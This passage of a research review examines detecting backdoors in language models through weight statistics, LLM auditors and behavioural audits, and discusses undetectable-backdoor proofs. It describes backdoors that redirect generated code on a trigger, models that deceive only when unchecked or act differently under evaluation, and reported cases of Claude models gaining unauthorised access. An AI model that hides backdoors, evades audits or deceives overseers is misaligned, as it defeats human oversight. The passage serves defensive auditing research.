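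Even where norms worked, the largest changes weren't in the matrices that mattered most to the attack. In the 1.5B model, poisoning increased the norms of the MLP's gate matrices by 2.9% and those of its output matrices by 1.9%. Lelle then ran a poisoned adapter and replaced the outputs of one type of matrix, four layers at a time, with those from a clean adapter. At the best choice of layers, this reduced attack success from 73% to 10% for the gate matrices and to 3% for the output matrices.

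Lelle also tested the adapters by running them with about 40 phrases placed before the prompt. The phrases left out the trigger but included other RFC references, many of which also set off the Qwen backdoors. A threshold set on the 1.5B model correctly classified all seven 7B adapters and all four Llama adapters tried, without adjustment. Without the RFC references, the test found 83% to 87% of the poisoned 1.5B adapters.

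### Linear classifiers and the TrojAI programme

A linear classifier can take the weights themselves as input instead of their norms or singular values. It multiplies each weight by a coefficient and sums the results. The sum is again a one-number summary, but the coefficients are learned from labelled models rather than derived from a definition of the mechanism.

Bulut (2026) reports in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* that Huster and colleagues (2024) got good results this way on several backdoor detection benchmarks, after subtracting the weights of a reference model. Their method also needs labelled clean and poisoned models. According to Khilar, Huster and colleagues observed that a model with spare capacity might hide poisoning well enough to resist weight analysis altogether.

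The largest test of weight statistics comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity began in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), covers models for tasks ranging from malware detection to reinforcement learning. One team calculated norms, ranks, entropies and singular values for each weight matrix and trained standard classifiers on them. Over seven rounds of testing, the classifiers' ROC-AUC was between 0.95 and 0.99 in five rounds, but 0.75 for object detection and 0.72 in the third malware round, down from 0.99 in the first two malware rounds. Success on one set of models therefore didn't guarantee success on the next, even for the same kind of task.

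Detection became less accurate as models grew, even with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large model can spread a backdoor over many small changes, whereas a small one needs larger changes that stand out. They also point out that larger models yield more statistics, so the classifier needs more labelled models to avoid overfitting. Some of the drop in accuracy could therefore come from having too few labelled models rather than from less noticeable changes in the weights.

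The programme concluded that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when reference models are available, but is significantly less effective on large, complex ones. Trigger inversion runs the model and works backwards to an input that sets off the backdoor. According to the report, it is arguably the most successful approach, especially for larger models.

The programme also found that models nobody had tampered with sometimes had "natural" triggers, learned from accidental patterns in the training data, such as cows usually standing on grass. A clean label means only that nobody planted a backdoor, so a detector that flags a model labelled clean may have found a real trigger.

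### Recovering a word of the trigger

Khilar's method outputs one token that is probably part of the trigger, which gives an auditor more to check than a classifier's label does. It also requires no poisoned models for comparison.

The idea is that if fine-tuning taught a model to respond to a particular token, it must have changed how some early layers process that token. Khilar examines the matrices that take in the residual stream, namely the query, key and value matrices and the input matrices of the MLP. Let $x_l(k)$ be the typical input to these matrices in layer $l$ when the current token is $k$. Khilar scores a layer's attention matrices and its MLP matrices as two separate groups. If fine-tuning changed the $n$ matrices of a group by $\Delta W_1, \dots, \Delta W_n$, the token's raw score is the average length of the vectors that these changes produce from $x_l(k)$:

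$$r_l(k) = \frac{\|\Delta W_1 x_l(k)\| + \dots + \|\Delta W_n x_l(k)\|}{n}.$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the suspect model's weights minus those of a clean fine-tune of the same original model, so changes common to both cancel.

To find $x_l(k)$ without running the suspect model, Khilar runs the original model, which the auditor trusts, on each token after five neutral openings such as "In the year" and averages the results. This replaces the token's embedding with the input the layer actually receives, as the effective embedding did for head 10.7. The averaged inputs led to the right word in all twelve test models, most of which had some early layers frozen during training, while inputs from a token without context did so in eight.

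Ranking tokens by raw score hardly works, because some tokens score high after any fine-tuning. Their vectors lie along the directions that fine-tuning the original model tends to change most. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the raw scores of two unrelated fine-tunes without backdoors, so one set of scores would predict about 61% of the variance in the other.

Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal range. Five clean fine-tunes form ten pairs, and the raw scores for those pairs give a mean $\mu_l(k)$ and a standard deviation $s_l(k)$ for every token. The standardised score is

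$$z_l(k) = \frac{r_l(k) - \mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}.$$

Suppose a common word has a raw score of 10, but averages 9.5 in the clean pairs with a standard deviation of 1. A trigger word has a raw score of 3, but averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The common word ranks first by raw score. Subtracting each word's average and dividing by its standard deviation gives standardised scores of 0.5 for the common word and 10 for the trigger, so the trigger ranks first. On three models where Khilar tried both scores, he identified a trigger token with the standardised score in all three and with the raw score in none.

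This amounts to a separate null distribution for each token, measured on real fine-tunes. Khilar also tried to derive these distributions from a formula, but the results had an average correlation of only 0.06 with the measured ones. The formula was a poor substitute for trained weights, as the random-subspace baseline was for pairs of heads. The clean fine-tunes don't have to be trained on the suspect model's task, so they are easier to obtain than hundreds of poisoned adapters.

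The final step takes each token's highest standardised score across five early layers and both groups of matrices, drops punctuation and very short fragments, and outputs the top token. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it output "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar fixed the scoring method before making the test models. The method then identified an exact token of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2 medium. The 14 models used only six different trigger phrases, and Khilar notes that the two used in GPT-2 medium had already influenced the choice of which layers to scan. Even so, guessing can't explain an exact match among tens of thousands of tokens.

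It is less clear whether the score responds to a word's role as a trigger or just to its frequency in the training data. Khilar included harmless decoy phrases, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", so that the method couldn't succeed just by finding an unusual opening. But each word of the trigger also occurred in two of the decoys, so it appeared in the training data about three times as often as a word from only one decoy.

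An earlier experiment suggests that a trigger word's rank depends on both training on the trigger phrase and the backdoor itself. By raw score, the trigger word "protocol" ranked between first and fifth in three backdoored models and 18,686th in an ordinary clean fine-tune. It ranked 107th in a counterpart trained on the phrase with honest answers throughout. Training on the phrase apparently accounted for most of the rise in rank, and the backdoor accounted for the rest.

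### A trace that outlasts the backdoor

Khilar then restored every scanned weight to its value in the original model, and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The backdoor therefore doesn't need the changes that reveal the trigger. No block of four layers was necessary either. Khilar had to restore the first 7 to 15 layers, depending on the model, to disable the backdoor.

The reverse also happened in one Qwen model. Further training of its early layers on clean data destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked the trigger first. The statistic shows that training once singled out a token, but only running the model can show whether the token still has any effect.

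A recovered token can be used for such a test and also for a simple defence, which is to delete the token from every prompt. In six models, this reduced average attack success from 100% to 5% without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions.

An auditor can also use these scores to test whether a model has a backdoor at all, by flagging any model whose top score exceeds the highest value from clean models. Khilar found that this threshold wrongly flagged two of six clean models, because those two were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight difference removed both errors, but with only six clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 39%.

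The tests also haven't shown how large a model the method can handle. None of the models in the main tests had more than about 500 million parameters, and all the backdoors came from one artificial task. The attackers in these tests weren't trying to hide from the statistic, and an attacker who knows the statistic can defeat it.

### A language model with a one-page summary

Bulut used a language model to judge the weight difference, and tested it on enough clean models to estimate its false-positive rate. In an earlier pilot, Bulut had given a frontier model the raw weights and tools to run its own analysis. The frontier model picked out the backdoored model in all 17 pairs when it could compare it with a clean version, but flagged only 2 of 17 when it judged models one at a time.

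The main study used fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3 270M that wrote code for web requests. In the backdoored models, a trigger phrase made the code send its request to a different address, such as one ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". A fixed program turned each weight difference into a page with two tables.

The first table on the page lists tokens that lie along the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the model's output matrices. The second concerns only the last MLP. If $e_a$ is the embedding of token $a$, the program calculates

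$$W_U\big(\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{fine-tuned}}(e_a) - \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{original}}(e_a)\big),$$

with a small correction for the final normalisation. This gives a change for every token's logit, like a column of the expanded OV matrix. The program does this for 115 tokens that occur in typical answers and lists the five tokens that each one raises most. On one backdoored model's page, the row for "test" listed five forms of "invalid". None of 22 clean fine-tunes raised "invalid" there.

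OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then received the page, six example tasks and a short description of what the fine-tuning was meant to change. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and correctly described the change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%, and Bulut calculates with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 4.1%. When backdoor examples made up 4% of the training data instead of 11% or 22%, it flagged only 11 of 16 backdoored models.

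GPT-6 Astra's verdicts depended on the evidence. It flagged none of the 47 models when Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, but flagged 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other rows. It flagged only one when the brief allowed the redirect. A classifier trained on clean and poisoned models cannot take account of what the customer asked for.

Bulut also trained clean models on as many ".invalid" addresses, but only in tasks that asked for them. The word appeared on only 2 of 736 such pages, so training on a word rarely made it appear here. But the original model could already write these addresses on request, so it had little to learn from the examples.

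The page also shows how much a single number can miss. For every row, the program calculates how far its top token stands out from the clean fine-tunes. The row for "test" scored 9.9, but the highest row on a clean page scores anywhere from 5.8 to 14.2. What revealed the backdoor was which word the row contained. Bulut compared several ways of judging the same pages, with thresholds set in advance:

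| Method applied to the page | Backdoored models flagged, of 47 | Clean models flagged, of 320 | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 | 7 | 0.968 |
| Logistic regression on each row | 15 | 0 | 0.945 |
| Rule that looks for new words in addresses | 40 | 26 | 0.929 |
| Highest score on the page | 0 | 0 | 0.838 |

The rule in the third row, a short script, found as many backdoors as GPT-6 Astra but raised more false alarms. In the comparison Bulut had planned, which also varied the brief, GPT-6 Astra had a balanced accuracy of 92.8% and the script 88.8%. The interval for the difference included zero, so the study doesn't show that a language model does better than a script. The logistic regression also found 40 of the 47 backdoors when its threshold was chosen afterwards to match GPT-6 Astra's false alarms. Producing the page seems to matter more than the choice of method for reading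 it.

Bulut had designed the page with this redirect in mind, and it was much less useful for other changes:

| Planted behaviour | Models flagged |
|---|---|
| Redirect to a different ending, ".localhost" | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a similar-looking address | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another address | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 |
| Harmful changes proposed by another language model | 2 of 16 |

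The method seems to work when a backdoor replaces one whole token with another at a position the page covers. Relation scores for attention heads have a similar weakness.

In a small test on a larger model, Gemma 3 1B, GPT-6 Astra flagged all nine backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones. The row that showed the redirect stood out about twice as much as in the smaller model, so the highest score on the page, which had been useless for the smaller model, now separated the two groups. Lelle's statistic weakened between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but the tests described here used full fine-tunes, a different statistic and much smaller models. The two results don't establish whether detection generally gets easier or harder as models grow.

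### The same audit with the model running

GPT-6 Astra flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters from summary statistics of their weights. The backdoors worked, but the page of statistics covered the wrong part of the model. The adapters changed only attention matrices, so the second table, which covered the last MLP, was empty. The first table listed a form of "invalid" for only seven adapters.

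As an alternative, Bulut ran the original and fine-tuned models once each on the six example tasks, together with their correct answers. A program listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely at each point in an answer. GPT-6 Astra then judged this list the same way it had judged the other page.

| Models | Flagged from the weights | Flagged from the outputs |
|---|---|---|
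| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tunes, same seeds | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Backdoored adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

For full fine-tunes the difference could be chance (p = 0.07), because only eight models got different verdicts, but for adapters it is very large. The check takes twelve passes through a small model and doesn't use the trigger. It works because, even without the trigger, these models gave "invalid" a higher probability than before where "test" was the right answer, though the increase was seldom large enough to change what they wrote. The check would miss a backdoor that stayed completely inactive without its trigger.

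*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) also combines weights with a running model. According to Bulut, the method uses the top singular vectors of the weight difference to detect inputs that activate a backdoor. Khilar reports that it flagged 56% to 100% of these inputs and wrongly flagged at most 1% of others.

The singular value decomposition shows what running the model adds. If $u_i$, $v_i$ and $s_i$ are the singular vectors and values of $\Delta W$, fine-tuning changes a matrix's output for input $x$ by

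$$\Delta W x = \sum_i s_i\,(v_i \cdot x)\,u_i.$$

A monitor can measure how strongly a real input $x$ excites each direction. An auditor who doesn't run the suspect model has to substitute something for $x$, such as Khilar's average input for each token, or examine the directions alone. In three of the models Bulut used to develop the page, the top 16 directions typically accounted for only 15% to 19% of the squared norm of the change to an MLP's output matrix. These directions revealed both the old and the new address ending in 10 of 17 backdoored models.

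The monitor protects a deployed model, but it can flag a trigger only when someone uses it. Khilar's statistic and Bulut's page can give reason to suspect a trigger before then.

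## Dangerous mechanisms: what an audit would need from weight statistics

Auditors of the most capable models worry about behaviour that nobody planted or described in advance, such as deceiving overseers or pursuing a goal the developer didn't intend. Weight statistics have detected planted triggers, which are easier targets, but that success carries over to unplanted behaviour only under further conditions.

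### The case for auditing weights

Testing shows what a model does on the inputs someone tried. GPT-2 small's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts, but the same weights determine the response to every one. Bulut divides a backdoor into a condition and an effect. A test reveals the effect only if its input meets the condition. The weights that produce the effect are always present, so analyzing them might reveal it even if the auditor doesn't know the condition. The auditor also doesn't have to run a model that may be unsafe.

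Another advantage of weight statistics, such as eigenvalues, is that they are the same whether or not anyone is testing the model. A model may recognise a test and behave differently, and one that behaves well whenever it detects a test could pass every behavioural test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its own argument that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes. It also allows that some misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than expected.

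Finally, a developer could calculate the same statistic for each version of a model and compare the values, without writing new test questions as the models improve.

These are good reasons to try, but they show only that the weights determine the behaviour, not that anyone can infer the behaviour from them. A compiled program also determines what a computer will do when it runs, yet programmers still find it hard to tell what an unfamiliar one does.

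### What equation would deception satisfy?

Copying can be described mathematically as an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue, so an auditor can look for it without knowing whether the vector represents a name, a plural or a line of code.

Deception can't be defined this way, because it depends on what the vectors mean. Roughly, a model deceives someone if it tries to make them believe a claim by asserting it, even though the model's own information contradicts the claim. Suppose $t$ is the residual-stream direction that represents "this claim is true" and $a$ is the direction that leads the model to assert the claim. One could then calculate $a^\top M t$ for each component and look for negative values, which would mean that evidence for a claim makes the model less likely to assert it.

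However, researchers would normally find $t$ and $a$ by running the model on many true and false statements, so the result would not be a statistic of the weights alone. A negative value would also be harmless if the model were writing dialogue for a liar or listing common misconceptions.

The more worrying kind of deception is selective, and a single matrix can't express it. Let $t$ now be a number, 1 if the claim is true according to the model's information and −1 if it is false. Let $m$ be 1 if someone will check the answer and −1 if nobody will. An honest model answers $t$, while a selectively deceptive model answers $tm$, which is the truth only when someone will check. If all four combinations are equally common, $tm$ has no correlation with either $t$ or $m$, so the best linear approximation to $tm$ from $t$ and $m$ is zero.

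Two neurons in an MLP can calculate it exactly:

$$tm = \max(0,\, t+m) + \max(0,\, -t-m) - 1.$$

The two neurons have input weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and each has an output weight of 1. Multiplying the output weights by the input weights, as one does to get a head's OV matrix, gives (1 − 1, 1 − 1) = (0, 0). An auditor relying on a statistic of that product would conclude that these neurons do nothing.

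Even if a statistic recognised the pattern, that would not be enough to detect deception. Suppose $m$ is 1 when a user asks "Is this claim true?" and −1 when the user asks "Is this claim false?" The honest answer, with 1 for yes and −1 for no, is again $tm$, and the same two neurons compute it. Other parts of the model determine what $m$ represents, and therefore whether these neurons help the model to lie or to answer a negated question.

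A hidden goal is harder still to define, since a goal appears in choices across many situations and could involve any number of components. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) lists white-box techniques, which it characterises by their access to weights or activations, as one of three approaches to auditing for hidden or deceptive objectives. To build a statistic, an auditor also needs a description of what to look for, and the descriptions used for copying, suppression, composition and induction include nothing that represents a falsehood or a goal.

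### Parts of the model that the statistics leave out

In GPT-2 small, the MLPs have twice as many weights as the attention heads, but most of the statistics cover only the heads. Bulut's page is a partial exception because it uses the last MLP's actual output for single tokens, including the nonlinear step. A matrix product would miss the two neurons in the example because it omits that step. Bulut's page would miss them only for other reasons, such as if they were in an earlier layer, or if $m$ depended on the context and not on the current token.

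In many current models, heads also share keys and values. Under grouped-query attention, each head still has its own query and output weights, so its OV matrix is well defined and Yamagiwa and colleagues' projection kernel still works for query composition. But for key and value composition, the kernel uses only the later head's key or value weights. Groups of four heads share these weights in Llama-3-8B, so all four would get the same result, and the auditor couldn't tell which of them uses the link.

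Multi-head latent attention goes further by compressing the residual stream in each layer into one short vector. The layer normalises this vector and uses it to calculate every head's values and most of each key. A separate path supplies the rest of the key, which depends on position. DeepSeek introduced this design in DeepSeek-V2 and also uses it in the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) studied the design in a model they trained with 114 million parameters, a 512-dimensional residual stream and a 128-dimensional compressed vector.

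The shared vector raises the similarity score that two heads would get by chance. In this model, the part of a head's keys that doesn't depend on position has 48 dimensions. Two random 48-dimensional subspaces of a 512-dimensional space have an expected projection kernel of 48²/512 = 4.5. But all the heads in a layer read through the same 128 dimensions, and two random 48-dimensional subspaces within those have an expected kernel of 48²/128 = 18. An auditor who used the first baseline would conclude that every pair of heads in a layer was unusually similar, when the similarity comes from the model's design.

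Normalising the compressed vector also affects copying scores. The earlier matrix with 10, −1, −1 and −1 on its diagonal has an eigenvalue copying score of 0.54. Suppose the first token's compressed vector is five times as long as the others. Normalisation makes the vectors equally long, so the first column shrinks to a fifth relative to the rest. The eigenvalues are then in the proportions 2, −1, −1 and −1, and the score falls to −0.2, so this best-known statistic now indicates suppression instead of copying. A count of negative diagonal entries would not change, because each entry keeps its sign.

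S and colleagues identified the heads' functions by running the model on 50 passages. From the weights, they measured how many directions the compression uses by counting the singular values needed to reach 99% of the sum of their squares. Layer 15 used the most, 88 of 128, and was the layer where disturbing the input had the largest effect on their measure of importance. Layer 7 used nearly as many, 85, but had the lowest importance of all 24 layers. The importance measure is only a correlation, and the model is tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about DeepSeek's own models. But they give an auditor a reason not to treat a layer's rank as a sign of its importance.

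### Nothing clean to compare with

The methods of Khilar and Bulut both need a trusted original model and clean fine-tunes of it. Bulut used only clean fine-tunes made with the same training settings as the models under review. A company that receives a fine-tuned model from a contractor may well have all of this.

When a model learned a behaviour in its original training, there is no trusted earlier model to compare it with. The only earlier weights are the random initial ones, and subtracting those leaves everything the model learned. Comparing it with a second model trained from scratch doesn't help much, because two networks can compute the same function with different weights. Researchers would first have to match up the two networks' heads and dimensions, and any matching errors would appear in the weight difference along with the behaviour they were looking for.

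As a partial substitute, developers could compare the checkpoints they saved before and after a particular stage, such as reinforcement learning. This would cover behaviour acquired in that stage, if the earlier checkpoint was sound. To get a null distribution, they would also have to repeat the stage several times without producing the unwanted behaviour. That would be very expensive for a large model, and they would need some other way to know that the repeats were free of the behaviour.

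An auditor can also work without a reference. In recent work that Bulut cites, two language models audited single checkpoints, including models with 8 to 31 billion parameters in which someone had planted a backdoor by editing a few neurons. The auditors could examine the weights and run the models. On 103 unedited public checkpoints, one auditor flagged two. The other flagged one and gave no verdict on the remaining 102. So few false alarms are encouraging, but the second auditor had few because it almost never reached a verdict, and the lack of a verdict doesn't show that a checkpoint is safe.

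### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A developer who knows which statistic an auditor will use can defeat it with little loss in the model's performance. Cryptographers have shown that in some cases no better statistic exists for the auditor to switch to.

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, compare two distributions of models, those from honest training and those from a procedure that plants a backdoor. Let $h$ be a model from the first and $\tilde h$ a model from the second. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient algorithm $A$ that outputs 1 to flag a model,

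$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1] - \Pr[A(h)=1]\big|$$

is negligible. The first term is the detection rate and the second is the false-alarm rate. A detector that flagged 30% of the backdoored models would therefore also flag almost exactly 30% of the clean ones, and its ROC-AUC would be about 0.5.

How strong this is depends on what $A$ can access. In the black-box version, $A$ can only send the model inputs and observe the outputs. In the white-box version, it receives a complete description of the model. Every weight statistic in use is an efficient algorithm that can be run on such a description, so a white-box proof rules out all of them, along with any efficient ones invented later. Goldwasser and colleagues also define "statistic-access" undetectability, which concerns statistical queries over the data, not numbers calculated from weights.

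According to *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), the black-box result uses digital signatures and holds for any class of models. The white-box result covers a particular construction based on random Fourier features, a simple kind of model in which one layer's weights are random and stay fixed during training. It also assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. Khilar adds that the original paper has a similar result for two-layer networks with random ReLU features, under a different hardness assumption.

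Later work has extended the results to more realistic models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) applies the same definition, in which the auditor has the architecture and all the weights, to networks whose workings have been deliberately obscured. Khilar also cites an extension to pretrained image models, and a result by Bogdanov and colleagues for a class of deep networks in which even an auditor with unlimited computing power would be unable to detect the backdoors.

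All these proofs assume an adversary who constructs the weights directly. Many real attackers can only add poisoned examples to the training data, and Khilar describes a reply by Kaneko that applies to them. To respond to a trigger, a model must contain a check for it. Attackers can install this check through poisoned data only if the model can learn it from examples, and a cryptographic signature check should be too hard to learn this way. Kaneko argues that someone who has the weights can also reconstruct any check that poisoned data can install.

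Khilar regards the recovery of trigger words as an example of this. But the argument doesn't guarantee that any particular statistic will find a learned trigger, and it doesn't apply to a developer who can write the weights directly. It is therefore more reassuring to a company checking a contractor's work than to a government checking a developer.

Neither side's argument settles the case of a goal that emerges by accident. The constructions in the proofs don't apply to such a goal, because ordinary training produced it and no adversary chose it to be hard to find. But Kaneko's argument is about checking for a trigger, and an accidental goal may not have one.

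Khilar also summarises three formal treatments of detection. In all three, a backdoor is easier to detect the more often the model's behaviour deviates and the more the trigger stands out from ordinary inputs. This weakens the case for weight audits as a complement to testing, because tests are also likely to miss the rarest behaviour. However, one of the three has a positive result for decision trees, in which the defender examines the mechanism and needs no queries.

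### How auditors work now

Current audits of large models rely mainly on behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes three approaches: fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which people or models try to expose problems.

Outside evaluators have used similar evidence. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested the model through an interface on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR (2026) reports that it also used background information and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided more evidence, including access to internal models and their raw chains of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out before answering).

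Much auditing consists of reading records of what models have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A quick first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

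*AuditBench* (2026) compared auditing tools by measuring how often an AI agent using them correctly identified hidden behaviours planted in models. The best tools helped the agent question the model and needed no access to its internals. Tools that needed access to the model's activations (the numbers it computes while running) raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents, but made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations.

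These white-box tools show what the model does with a particular input, which weight statistics don't, yet they still did worse than well-organised questioning. The comparison is indirect, because the tools aren't weight statistics. Bulut's direct comparison also found that the models' outputs revealed more than their weights, especially for adapters.

Questioning a model can miss biases that the model doesn't state, and other evidence might help find them. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models and measured how often each model openly used its bias in its written reasoning. Black-box audits tended to succeed more often when this rate was higher, with a correlation of 0.79. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) concerns a hidden behaviour that such audits fail to find. Weight statistics would be most valuable for detecting behaviours like this,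 but success on biases that auditors can already find by questioning wouldn't show that the statistics can detect hidden ones.

*How to train your model organism* also notes that an auditor with access to activations could almost certainly prompt the model and read its reasoning as well. It therefore recommends evaluating white-box methods together with black-box ones. The same reasoning applies to weights, since anyone who has them can run the model, on an isolated computer if necessary. A fair test of a weight statistic therefore measures what it adds to an audit that already includes running the model.

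Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe what current evidence lacks in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low, citing experience with earlier models, the training process, an alignment assessment and safeguards such as monitoring. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the conclusion was probably right, but mostly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

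This review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, but it identifies the need for a method with a known chance of detecting misalignment. Weight statistics can't yet provide one. Researchers have measured detection rates for planted triggers, but measuring one for misalignment would require models known to be misaligned in the relevant way and a statistic that defines what to look for.

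### Triage, corroboration and certification

How much this matters depends on how an auditor uses the number. An auditor might use it for triage, to choose what to examine first; for corroboration, to support a suspicion raised by other evidence; or for certification, to justify concluding that a model doesn't have the mechanism.

Bulut's results can illustrate the difference. GPT-6 Astra flagged 85% of the backdoored full fine-tunes from their weights and 2.2% of the clean ones. Suppose an auditor already thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains this kind of backdoor. By Bayes' rule, a flag raises the probability to

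$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.851}{0.1 \times 0.851 + 0.9 \times 0.022} \approx 81\%,$$

and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 1.7%. Both would be useful if the auditor could be sure of looking for this kind of backdoor. But the method missed every backdoor that changed a single character of an address. If that is the kind the auditor should be worried about, the absence of a flag leaves the probability at about 10%.

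A flag can be informative even if the statistic detects only a few mechanisms, because the auditor can investigate it. But the absence of a flag is informative only about mechanisms the statistic is known to detect. To certify a model, an auditor has to rely on the absence of a flag for every mechanism that matters.

The evidence best supports using weight statistics for triage. An auditor can test a candidate token from Khilar's method in minutes, so a wrong candidate wastes little time. Anthropic's search of its transcripts also began with a quick first pass, which set aside 98% of the material. A first pass can miss what matters, as Anthropic's earlier search missed an incident, so items with low scores still need some checking. When a mechanism is rare, most alarms are false, and a statistic saves work only if the follow-up test is quick.

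Some evidence supports using weight statistics to corroborate other findings, but only in limited circumstances. For head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, weight statistics agreed with measurements on text and with interventions, and the three together make a stronger case than any one alone. Such agreement is weaker evidence if researchers chose the statistic after seeing how the head behaves, or if the meaning of a high score depends on how the model encodes position.

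Nothing so far supports certification. Certification would require a definition of the dangerous mechanism, coverage of every part of the model that could implement it, and a miss rate measured on behaviour that arose the way the feared behaviour would. Detection depends on how a model acquired its behaviour. In *AuditBench*, average success across all tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviours into the models and trained the models not to reveal them. If the developer isn't trusted, certification would also have to address the undetectability proofs, probably through outside control over how the developer produced the weights.

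Behavioural evidence doesn't meet this standard either. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for rigorous third-party assessments of leading AI companies. But in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies also don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute.
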